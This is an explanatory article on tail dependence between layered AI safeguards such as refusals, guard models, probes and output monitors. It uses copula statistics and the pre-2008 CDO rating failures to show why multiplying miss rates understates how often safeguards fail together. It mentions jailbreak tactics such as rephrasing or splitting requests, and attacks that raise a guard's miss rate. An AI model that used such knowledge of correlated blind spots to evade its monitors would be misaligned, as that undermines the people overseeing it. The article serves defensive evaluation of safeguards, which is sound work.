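# Estimating tail dependence between AI safeguards

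## Why can the miss rates of separate safeguards not simply be multiplied?

Tail dependence between AI safeguards is their tendency to fail on the same rare inputs. The term comes from statistics, where it describes how often one quantity takes an extreme value when another does. Developers usually put several safeguards around a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that generates text in response to a prompt), hoping that one will stop what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. How much safety it adds depends on the chance that every safeguard fails on the same input, and that chance is much harder to establish than the failure rate of any single safeguard.

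Developers use several safeguards because none is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

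### The usual safeguards

The innermost safeguard is the model's own refusal of harmful requests, which developers train partly by exposing the model to attacks. Input filters examine a prompt before the model processes it. The simplest compare the text with a list of known patterns, while others are classifiers that sort text into harmful and harmless. A guard model is a separate language model used only to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a policy.

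Output monitors check the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant built at the AI company Anthropic, the exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt, in batches as the model generates it. Including the prompt helps because some harmful responses look innocent without it. The same system also uses linear probes. As a model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of these and converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

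Agents are models that act through tools such as a command line or a database, so their actions need checking as well as their text. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests a rule layer that compares each proposed action with 174 text patterns before the action runs. Other monitors search the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of a harmful plan. Human review is usually the last resort. According to Bengio and colleagues, its weak points are that people tend to trust the machine and can decide only so quickly.

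OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability. They include trained refusals, safety classifiers on text and activations, monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task, and detection of misuse after the fact. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal layer alone therefore lets through 8.5% of these requests.

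Safeguards form a stack when harm gets through only if every one of them misses it. Any single layer can block a request, so refusals of harmless requests accumulate as layers are added. Some arrangements of several classifiers are not stacks in this sense. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, roughly a tenth, to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. This saves compute, but harm escapes the pair if *either* classifier misses it, so their miss rates should not be multiplied. Two such classifiers that each missed 10% of attacks, independently of each other, would together miss 19%.

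### Counting misses, alone and together

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 attacks to a guard model and a probe and records whether each safeguard catches each attack. The figures are invented.

| | Probe misses | Probe catches | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Guard model misses** | 37 | 63 | 100 |
| **Guard model catches** | 63 | 837 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, for both the guard model and the probe. The joint miss rate is the share that both let through, which is 37 in 1,000, or 3.7%. The probe's conditional miss rate is its miss rate on the harmful inputs that the guard model missed, which is 37 in 100, or 37%.

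Two safeguards are independent if the conditional miss rate equals the ordinary one, meaning that the probe is just as likely to miss an attack whether or not the guard model misses it. In this example, the top left cell holds 37 attacks. Under independence it would hold 10, because the probe would miss 10% of the 100 attacks that the guard model misses.

The correlation φ (phi) condenses the table into one number. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. It is 0 under independence and 1 when the two safeguards miss exactly the same attacks, and it falls below 0 when each tends to catch what the other misses. From the table,

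φ = (37 × 837 − 63 × 63) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 0.3.

### The case for multiplying

If safeguards fail independently, their joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates, which shrinks quickly as safeguards are added. Before examining which failures different alignment techniques share, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion cases, which is a hundred million times less often than the single technique fails. But if the ten always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique, and nine of them add no protection.

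Multiplying the miss rates therefore makes sense only if the safeguards plausibly fail independently. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, recommend stacking different guardrails because their mistakes "are likely to be uncorrelated". This is a guess about behaviour from design, though it has some basis, since a list of text patterns and a neural network work so differently that one might expect them to miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), object that advocates of stacking have argued from how dissimilar the mechanisms look instead of estimating how often they fail together.

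*CivicShield* (2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots. For an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation, it multiplies the estimated chances of getting past four of the layers: 0.30 for a filter on meaning, 0.15 for a component that tracks the state of the conversation, 0.20 for an anomaly detector and 0.05 for human escalation. The product is 0.00045, or 0.045%. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. *CivicShield* immediately adds that the assumption "must be critically examined", because the first three layers all depend on an understanding of meaning and may fail together.

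The human layer's 5% miss rate describes how reviewers perform on cases that have been flagged. In *CivicShield*, the conversation tracker uses signals from the anomaly detector to decide how much human attention a conversation gets, so an attack that slips past both may never reach a reviewer. The reviewer's conditional miss rate would then be close to 100%, and the combined miss rate would be about 0.9%, the product of the other three layers' rates. This is twenty times the published figure, even if the automated layers miss attacks independently of one another.

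*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a similar calculation, with figures it labels as illustrative. A model refuses 60% of a certain class of attack, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, gets through. It too lists exceptions, such as layers built from the same family of models or layers that cannot process the same language. It keeps the product as a starting point because it at least shows which attacks have only one effective control. That is a sensible use of the product, but it needs a correction before it can serve as an estimate of risk.

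### What correlation adds

For two layers the correction is exact and takes a few lines to derive. Let X₁ be 1 if the first safeguard misses an attack and 0 if it catches it, and let X₂ be the same for the second. The average of X₁ is the miss rate p₁. Its variance is p₁(1 − p₁), because squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both safeguards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, and the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. A correlation is the covariance over the product of the two standard deviations:

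φ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging gives

**P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).**

The first term is the familiar product. The second is what multiplication leaves out, and it vanishes only when φ is 0 (or when one of the layers never misses or always does). With both miss rates at 10%, the square root comes to 0.09, and a φ of 0.3 gives 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, the 3.7% of the invented table. The same sum for layers that each miss 1% turns out worse for anyone who multiplies:

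| φ | Joint miss rate, each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate, each layer misses 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.307% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

When two layers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation φ, their joint miss rate is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p times the product of their separate miss rates. At a φ of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 3.7 times the product for two 10% layers and about 31 times the product for two 1% layers. For any fixed positive φ, this ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero. Even a φ of 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible, makes the joint miss rate of two 1% layers about six times the product.

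For two layers with the same miss rate p, the conditional miss rate is p + φ(1 − p). As p shrinks, this approaches φ, whereas under independence it would shrink along with p. A developer who cuts both miss rates from 10% to 1% and multiplies them will expect the joint miss rate to fall a hundredfold. With φ fixed at 0.3, it falls only about twelvefold. But φ may rise or fall as safeguards improve, so the developer has to measure it again for the new pair.

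A low φ can also mislead when the two miss rates differ. If one safeguard misses far fewer attacks than the other, their misses cannot coincide completely, so φ cannot reach 1. For p₁ ≤ p₂ its maximum, as Yang sets out, is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

Take a layer that misses 1% and another that misses 10%. The maximum is about 0.30. A φ of 0.30 between these two means that the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses, while between two 10% layers the same value leaves most of the benefit of stacking intact. It is therefore worth asking for both miss rates whenever someone quotes a φ. (The joint miss rate has a ceiling of its own, since it can never exceed the lower of the two miss rates.)

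A second layer can still help when its misses are correlated with the first layer's. Alotaibi and Ahmed express the benefit of adding one as p₁ × (1 − the second layer's conditional miss rate), which is positive as long as the second layer catches anything the first lets through. In the invented table, the guard model lets through 100 attacks and the probe stops 63 of them. If the two layers' misses were independent, the probe would stop 90. Adding the probe cuts the number of successful attacks by nearly two thirds, and the developer's only mistake is to report 10 successes instead of 37.

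### Every rate belongs to a set of inputs

The miss rates p₁ and p₂ each depend on both the safeguard and the set of inputs. Yang's rule layer misses 6.1% of the harmful actions in one test collection and 52.9% in another. The developers had patched the rules after finding gaps on the first collection, and the second covers areas such as cloud credentials and databases that the default rules do not target. The change of subject was enough to raise the miss rate, without an attacker adapting to the rules.

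Changing the attack has the same effect on neural safeguards. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% under one class of automated attack and 19% under another, although the second attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget. If an attacker used the second attack, multiplying miss rates with the 3% figure would underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of about six, even if the safeguards' misses were independent.

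The identity also requires that both safeguards face the same inputs. Testers often break this condition without noticing when they tune a separate attack against each safeguard and compare the results. The prompt that gets past a probe then differs from the one that gets past the guard model, so the comparison doesn't measure how often one prompt gets past both. Order can also matter, because deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions to it changes what the next layer receives.

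Miss rates from different publications can't simply be multiplied, because they are almost always measured on different attacks. Astra's refusals miss 8.5% of OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks. The guard model misses 3% of a set of attacks on a much smaller model, generated from a public list of 100 harmful requests. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.26%, but this is not the joint miss rate for either set of attacks, even if the two safeguards are independent.

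## What is tail dependence, and what does ordinary correlation leave out?

The correlation φ describes two safeguards at one pair of miss rates. A developer can't use it to predict how often they will miss together once both become stricter, because φ comes from yes-or-no verdicts. These hold less information than the underlying scores, since a verdict records only which side of a threshold a score fell on.

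Most safeguards, like the probe, compute a number called a suspicion score before deciding whether to block an input. They block it if the score reaches a threshold the developer chose, so a miss is a harmful input that scores below the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the safeguard misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, every safeguard in a deployed stack sees the same prompt, so each harmful input receives one score from each safeguard. For two safeguards, we can plot each input as a point, with one safeguard's scores on each axis. The joint misses are the attacks that both safeguards score as harmless. Both their scores are low, so they lie in the bottom left corner of the graph, which statisticians call the joint lower tail.

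### Separating the scores from their dependence

Raw scores from different safeguards are hard to compare, since a 0.2 from a probe and a 0.2 from a guard model may mean different things. Ranks remove this problem by replacing each score with the share of harmful inputs that score no higher on the same safeguard. An attack with a rank of 0.03 has a lower suspicion score on that safeguard than 97% of attacks. Each safeguard's ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, however its raw scores were distributed, so any pattern in the pairs of ranks comes from dependence between the safeguards.

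A copula is the function that describes this pattern. For two safeguards, C(u, v) is the share of harmful inputs that rank at or below u on the first and at or below v on the second. Abe Sklar introduced the term in 1959, along with the theorem that makes it useful. As Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, sets it out, any joint distribution F splits into the separate distributions F₁ and F₂ and a copula:

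F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

The theorem also works in reverse, so any copula can be combined with any separate distributions. If x and y are the two thresholds, F₁(x) and F₂(y) are the shares of harmful inputs that score below them, which are the miss rates. Therefore

**P(both miss) = C(p₁, p₂).**

Multiplying miss rates amounts to choosing one particular copula, C(u, v) = uv, which describes independence.

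A copula does not change when someone rescales the scores without changing their order. For example, converting a probe's probabilities to log-odds keeps every attack's rank but usually changes the ordinary correlation between the probe's scores and another safeguard's. Ordinary correlation can also miss dependence altogether. Schmidt gives the example of a mean-zero normal variable and its square, which have zero correlation even though the first completely determines the second.

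### The tail dependence coefficients

Suppose a developer lowers both thresholds until each safeguard misses the same small share q of attacks. The second safeguard's conditional miss rate is then C(q, q)/q. The lower tail dependence coefficient is the value that this rate approaches as q shrinks to zero:

λ_L = lim (q → 0) P(second rank ≤ q | first rank ≤ q) = lim (q → 0) C(q, q)/q.

The upper coefficient describes the opposite corner:

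λ_U = lim (q → 1) P(second rank > q | first rank > q) = lim (q → 1) (1 − 2q + C(q, q))/(1 − q).

Both coefficients lie between 0 and 1. If λ_L is 0.25, the second safeguard still misses about a quarter of the attacks that the first misses, however strict both become. If λ_L is 0, that share falls toward 0 as both become stricter. Only the lower coefficient concerns misses, because the upper tail contains the attacks that both safeguards detect easily.

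The conditional miss rate is q + φ(1 − q), so φ approaches the tail dependence coefficient λ_L as the thresholds fall and q shrinks. The earlier calculation held φ at 0.3 while both miss rates fell, which is close to assuming a tail dependence coefficient of 0.3. With no tail dependence, φ would fall towards zero and the joint miss rate would fall faster.

This argument applies when a developer moves the thresholds on existing scores. Retraining a safeguard changes the scores, and with them the copula.

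### Four copulas

The Gaussian copula is the dependence found among variables that jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. For two variables its only parameter is their correlation ρ. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, describe the usual way of building it, the one-factor model, in an account of how the finance industry used it to rate and price securities made from loans:

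Z_i = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i.

Here Z and all the ε_i are independent standard normal variables. In the original setting, Z_i is the value of company i, Z is the state of the market, and ε_i is whatever affects only that company. For safeguards, Z_i can stand for the suspicion score of safeguard i, transformed to fit a bell curve. Z is then whatever about an input raises the scores of all the safeguards, and ε_i is whatever affects only one. The squared weights add up to 1, so each Z_i has a variance of 1. Two safeguards share only the first term, so their correlation is ρ.

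Safeguard i misses when Z_i falls below Φ⁻¹(p_i), the point on the bell curve with a share p_i of the distribution to its left. Once Z is known, the misses are independent of one another, and each has probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p_i) − √ρ · Z) / √(1 − ρ)).

For safeguards with a 10% miss rate and a ρ of 0.5, this comes to 3.5% for an input with an average Z and 57% for one whose Z lies two standard deviations below the average. Most of the joint misses come from a minority of inputs with low Z. (*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies the same model to the errors of language models.)

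The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence at any correlation below 1, as Sibuya first proved in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960). If the first score lies t standard deviations below its average, the second has an expected value of −ρt and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To reach −t as well, the second score must fall a further (1 − ρ)t, which is t · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) of its own standard deviations. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the chance that the second score also reaches −t shrinks toward zero. With a ρ of 0.5, the distance is 0.74 standard deviations at a 10% threshold and 1.78 at a 0.1% threshold.

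The Student t copula has a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. To build it, take the same correlated normal variables and divide all of them by one shared random quantity. When this quantity happens to be close to zero, every variable becomes large at once. The most extreme values mostly arise this way, so they tend to arrive together. Both tail coefficients equal

λ = 2 · t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

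where t_{ν+1} is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. Four degrees of freedom and a ρ of 0.5 give a λ of 0.253. Even when ρ is 0, λ is about 0.076, which is why *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes that no general relation exists between linear correlation and tail dependence. As ν grows, the t copula turns into the Gaussian and λ goes to zero.

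The shared divisor can also push two scores to opposite extremes, so the t copula produces more inputs that one safeguard finds blatant and the other finds innocent. Nothing guarantees that real safeguards behave so symmetrically. The Clayton copula puts tail dependence only in the lower corner, and its formula is simple enough to check by hand:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0.

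When θ = 1, two safeguards that each miss 10% have a joint miss rate of 1/(10 + 10 − 1), or 5.3%, so the conditional miss rate is 53%. If each misses 1%, the joint rate is 1/199, or about 0.5%, and the conditional rate is 50.3%. Cutting both miss rates tenfold barely changes the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second one catches.

The Gumbel copula does the opposite, with tail dependence only in the upper corner:

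C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ ≥ 1.

| Copula | Lower tail coefficient (misses) | Upper tail coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian, ρ < 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student t, ρ > −1 | λ as above | the same |
| Clayton, θ > 0 | 2^(−1/θ) | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ > 1 | 0 | 2 − 2^(1/θ) |

### The same correlation with different tails

Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 points from a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.7 and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula with a θ of 2, giving every variable a standard normal distribution. The ordinary correlation is about 0.7 in both samples. So is a second summary, Kendall's rank correlation, at about 0.5. The upper corners nevertheless differ:

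| | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points above 2 on both axes | 43 | 70 |
| Points above 3 on both axes | 1 | 5 |

One point against five is weak evidence by itself, but the formulas give similar expected counts, about 1.1 and 4.0. If we reverse both axes, these points represent attacks that both safeguards miss. Each safeguard misses 2.3% of attacks in the first row and 0.13% in the second. The gap between the copulas widens as the safeguards become stricter.

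The Gumbel copula also shows why it matters which tail has the stronger dependence. Suppose two safeguards each miss 0.1% of attacks. If their scores follow this Gumbel copula, so that they agree most closely about blatant attacks, the second misses 5.7% of what the first misses. If the copula is reversed, so that they agree most closely about innocent-looking attacks, the second misses 59% of what the first misses. The ordinary correlation is the same in both cases, because reversing both variables leaves it unchanged. It averages over all attacks, and most of them score far from the region where both safeguards miss.

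A comparison between the Gaussian and t copulas, both with a ρ of 0.5, shows what happens as two safeguards become stricter together. The t copula here has four degrees of freedom. Each entry is the conditional miss rate, calculated from the formulas for the two distributions:

| Each safeguard misses | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 32.4% | 38.4% |
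| 1% | 1% | 12.9% | 28.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25.3% |

When each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the two copulas are hard to tell apart. In a test with 1,000 attacks, the Gaussian copula gives about 32 joint misses and the t copula about 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When each safeguard misses 0.1% of attacks, the copulas differ by a factor of about five. In a million attacks, the Gaussian copula gives about 54 joint misses and the t copula about 263, compared with one if the safeguards missed attacks independently.

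A developer who tested both safeguards at 10%, fitted a Gaussian copula and extrapolated to 0.1% could therefore be wrong by a factor of five, with no sign of it in the test data. The Gaussian estimate would still be far closer to the t copula's than the product of the miss rates is, and that product is what people actually use.

### Measures for the thresholds in use

In *Four Theorems and a Financial Crisis*, Embrechts summarizes Sibuya's theorem as saying that, whatever the correlation, extreme events occur fairly independently far enough into the tails. But with a ρ of 0.9, if two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand, each still misses 44% of the attacks that the other misses. If they each miss one in a million, that share is still roughly a quarter. It approaches zero in the limit, but no safeguard in use has a miss rate low enough to bring it close to zero. *Testing the Gaussian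 Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* warns that a zero tail dependence coefficient does not mean that the variables are independent in the tail.

Statisticians therefore also measure dependence at finite thresholds. The simplest measure, χ(u), is the conditional probability inside the definition of the tail coefficient, without the limit. For misses at a common miss rate q it is

χ(q) = C(q, q)/q,

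so each row of the table above is a value of χ. (The usual notation has u near 1, for the upper tail.)

A second measure, χ-bar, distinguishes between pairs whose χ goes to zero. OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients* lists it beside χ, with versions for the upper and lower tails. For misses,

χ-bar(q) = 2 ln q / ln C(q, q) − 1.

χ-bar is 0 at every threshold under independence. As q shrinks, it approaches ρ for a Gaussian copula and 1 for any copula with tail dependence. Pairs with a λ of zero can therefore have very different values of χ-bar.

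The Ledford–Tawn coefficient η contains the same information in a form that is easier to use. Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn described the joint tail as a power of q:

C(q, q) ≈ L(q) · q^(1/η),

where L(q) changes slowly compared with any power of q. In the limit, χ-bar equals 2η − 1. (Statisticians also call η "the coefficient of tail dependence", the same name that λ has, so it is worth checking which one a publication means.) From η a developer can read off what stricter thresholds will achieve. If both miss rates fall tenfold, the joint miss rate falls by a factor of about 10^(1/η):

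| | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| λ_L | 0 | 0 | 0.253 |
| χ-bar, in the limit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| η | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Joint miss rate falls by a factor of | 100 | about 22 | 10 |

These are also limits, and a pair of safeguards approaches them slowly as the miss rates fall. Under the Gaussian copula, the joint miss rate falls by a factor of 25 when both miss rates go from 10% to 1%, and by a factor of 24 when they go from 1% to 0.1%. Under the t copula, the factors are 13 and 11. Between 10% and 0.1%, χ-bar rises from 0.34 to 0.41 for the Gaussian copula and from 0.41 to 0.68 for the t copula, so neither is close to its limit at these miss rates.

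For a deployed stack, the values at the thresholds in use matter more than any limit. Developers cannot keep lowering a threshold indefinitely, because a safeguard that missed only one attack in a million might also block a large share of ordinary requests. The measured miss rates mentioned so far lie between 3% and 53%. A developer needs to know how often, at these rates, the second safeguard misses attacks that the first lets through. A pair of safeguards with a λ of zero can do worse on this measure than a pair with a small positive λ.

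Estimating the limit from ordinary test data is also error-prone. *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) shows that a model which assumes tail dependence will produce a positive estimate even for Gaussian data, where the limit is zero, because it treats the dependence remaining at finite thresholds as the limit. With a t copula the limit is above zero, but values measured at finite thresholds are higher still. In the table, the conditional miss rate at 10% is 38%, while the true λ is 25%.

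λ, χ and η describe the diagonal, where both safeguards miss the same share of attacks, but real safeguards rarely have equal miss rates. A guard model that misses 3% and a filter that misses 19%, for example, are well off the diagonal. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) argue in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that measures along the diagonal can understate how strongly extremes cluster. They prove that this cannot happen with the Gaussian copula, for which the diagonal gives the maximum, but the result does not hold for copulas in general. When miss rates differ, it is safer to use C(p₁, p₂)/p₁, the probability that the second safeguard misses an attack the first has missed, calculated at the thresholds actually in use.

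### When a safeguard records only verdicts

Many test logs record only whether each safeguard blocked each attack. These records are enough to calculate the joint miss rate at the thresholds used in the test, but not the tail dependence coefficient of the scores. That coefficient is a limit taken over ever lower thresholds, and binary results don't show which missed attacks had lower scores. Applying the formula to binary results anyway returns the conditional miss rate, however small q becomes.

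Sklar's theorem also implies that two columns of verdicts can't establish whether there is tail dependence. A copula is unique when the variables are continuous, but Schmidt notes that discrete data determine it only at the values that the separate distributions can take. Two columns of verdicts therefore determine C at a single point inside the square, (p₁, p₂), and infinitely many copulas pass through that point, some with tail dependence and some without.

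In the invented test of 1,000 attacks, the guard model and the probe each missed 100 and both missed 37, but these counts don't determine how often both would miss at lower thresholds. A Gaussian copula with a ρ of about 0.57 reproduces the counts, and so does a t copula with four degrees of freedom and a ρ of about 0.47. If the developer lowered both thresholds until each safeguard missed 0.1% of attacks, the conditional miss rate would be about 8% under the Gaussian copula and 25% under the t copula. Testing more attacks at the original thresholds would not help to choose between the copulas, because both predict the same miss rates there.

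The 0.57 is the tetrachoric correlation, the correlation that two hidden bell-curve scores would need to produce the observed verdicts. For the same table, φ is 0.3. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which fits the one-factor model to language models' errors, notes that the model requires the tetrachoric value. Using φ instead would make joint misses look rarer than they are. But the tetrachoric correlation assumes a Gaussian copula, so it isn't evidence that tail dependence is absent.

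Where scores exist, recording them takes little work. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to put them on a common scale. The method ranks the values in each column, gives ties their average rank and converts the ranks to positions on a bell curve. The correlation between the converted columns estimates ρ for a Gaussian copula. Like any correlation, it summarises the whole range of scores, so a developer would still have to count how many attacks fall below both thresholds as the thresholds move down.

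Some safeguards do not produce a score. A list of forbidden text patterns either matches or does not, and a model either refuses or answers. A developer could create a score for refusals by sampling the model's reply to each attack many times and calculating the share that are refusals. This does not work for a pattern list, so testing a stack that contains one can establish at most the conditional miss rate at the current settings.

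## What went wrong when finance misjudged how often loans default together?

In the years before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks sold huge quantities of securities that were safe only if loans did not default together. Credit rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, used the Gaussian copula to estimate the risk of this happening. They gave many of these securities the highest grade, AAA, and a large share of them later failed. People still disagree about how much the copula contributed to these failures.

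### Pooling and tranching

In a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a bank assembles a pool of loans, mortgages or bonds and sells ranked claims on the pool's income, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest-ranking (junior) tranche first and reach the senior tranche only after wiping out every tranche below it.

In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each defaults 10% of the time. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both default. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim defaults 1% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, it defaults 10% of the time, so pooling has not made it safer than either bond.

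The senior claim defaults only when both bonds default, just as a stack of two safeguards fails only when both miss. Coval and colleagues' formula for the default correlation is the same as the formula for φ when the two miss rates are equal. A correlation of 0.3 between the bonds therefore gives the senior claim a default rate of 3.7%, the same as the joint miss rate of the guard model and the probe in the invented test. The junior claim defaults if either bond does, which would happen 19% of the time if defaults were independent.

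With a third independent bond and a third claim, the most senior claim defaults only 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two of the three claims are safer than any of the bonds. A bank can also pool the junior claims from two separate two-bond pools and divide them again, creating a CDO-squared. The new senior claim defaults 3.6% of the time (19% of 19%), even though each of the pooled junior claims defaults 19% of the time. Its safety depends on the further assumption that the separate pools are independent of each other.

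### A simulation with 4,000 bonds

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how much errors in the inputs matter. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that did. The correlation was 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle ("mezzanine") tranche those from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche the rest. Each default cost the pool 0.5% of its value, so the senior tranche lost nothing unless more than 24 of the 100 bonds defaulted.

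The junior tranche defaulted in 97.52% of cases. The mezzanine tranche defaulted in 2.07% and was rated BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The senior tranche's default rate rounded to zero, and it was rated AAA, the highest rating. Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the pool at the same two points. The new junior tranche defaulted in 56.94% of cases, but the default rates of the new mezzanine and senior tranches rounded to zero, and both tranches were rated AAA. The second round had turned most of a pool of BBB− claims into AAA claims.

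They then changed one input at a time and rated the same tranches again:

| Tranche | Original rating | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Correlation 0.80 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, mezzanine | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| First round, senior | AAA | A+ | BBB− | BB | AAA | A+ |
| Second round, mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | CC | BBB− | Below the scale |
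| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AA+ | AAA | AAA |

Doubling the correlation lowered the first-round senior tranche's rating from AAA to A+, as did doubling every bond's chance of default. In the historical records of Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 1.65% of A+ bonds, so the drop means roughly nine times the risk of default. Yet doubling the default probability reduced the senior tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01%, compared with 8% for the mezzanine tranche and 55% for the junior one.

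The second round of tranching magnified the same errors. Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower the rating of the underlying bonds by only two steps, from BB+ to BB−, but it would lower the second-round mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff. It would lose a quarter if the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.60.

Higher correlation helps the junior tranche and hurts the senior one, because it makes both many defaults and no defaults more likely. If the correlation were perfect, every tranche would default 5% of the time, like the bonds themselves. An error in the correlation does not change the average loss on the pool, so someone who checked only the average would not notice it.

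The second-round senior tranche looks robust in this table partly because the simulation keeps the 40 pools independent throughout. Real pools were far from independent. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined 534 CDOs built from other securities. The average one held about 150 securities, which looks diverse, but about 70% of its value was in securities backed by home mortgages or home equity loans. Loans made in 2005 and 2006 accounted for about three quarters of it. A fall in house prices could therefore hit almost everything in the pool at once.

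### Li's model in practice

The agencies' method came from a paper that the actuary David Li published in 2000. Li estimated separately how long each loan was likely to last before defaulting, using past defaults or market prices, and then joined these estimates with a copula:

P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, T_d ≤ t_d) = C(F₁(t₁), …, F_d(t_d)).

T_i is the time until loan i defaults, and F_i is its distribution. This formula works with any copula. Li used the Gaussian copula as an example, and according to Donnelly and Embrechts, the industry generally applied it with one or several factors. The one-factor version uses the same correlation for every pair of loans, which saved a great deal of work because a pool of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs. The model was also quick to compute and easy to understand. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, had all adopted it.

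Market prices soon showed that something was wrong. An analyst can run the model backwards from a tranche's price to find the correlation that would produce it, called the tranche's implied correlation. Since the correlation is supposed to be a property of the loans in the pool, it should be the same for every tranche of that pool. In practice, as Donnelly and Embrechts explain, the implied correlation differed between tranches, and some prices could not be reproduced with any correlation. This happened because the single correlation was being adjusted to make up for errors elsewhere in the model.

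The same check works on safeguards that record scores. Suppose two safeguards' scores follow the t copula from the earlier comparison, with a ρ of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, but the developer assumes a Gaussian copula. The developer can work out which Gaussian ρ would reproduce the conditional miss rate at each threshold:

| Each safeguard misses | Conditional miss rate | Implied Gaussian ρ |
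|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 38.4% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 28.8% | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 0.80 |

If the Gaussian copula were right, the last column would be constant apart from sampling error. If it rises steadily as the thresholds become stricter, the model will underestimate joint misses at thresholds stricter than those tested.

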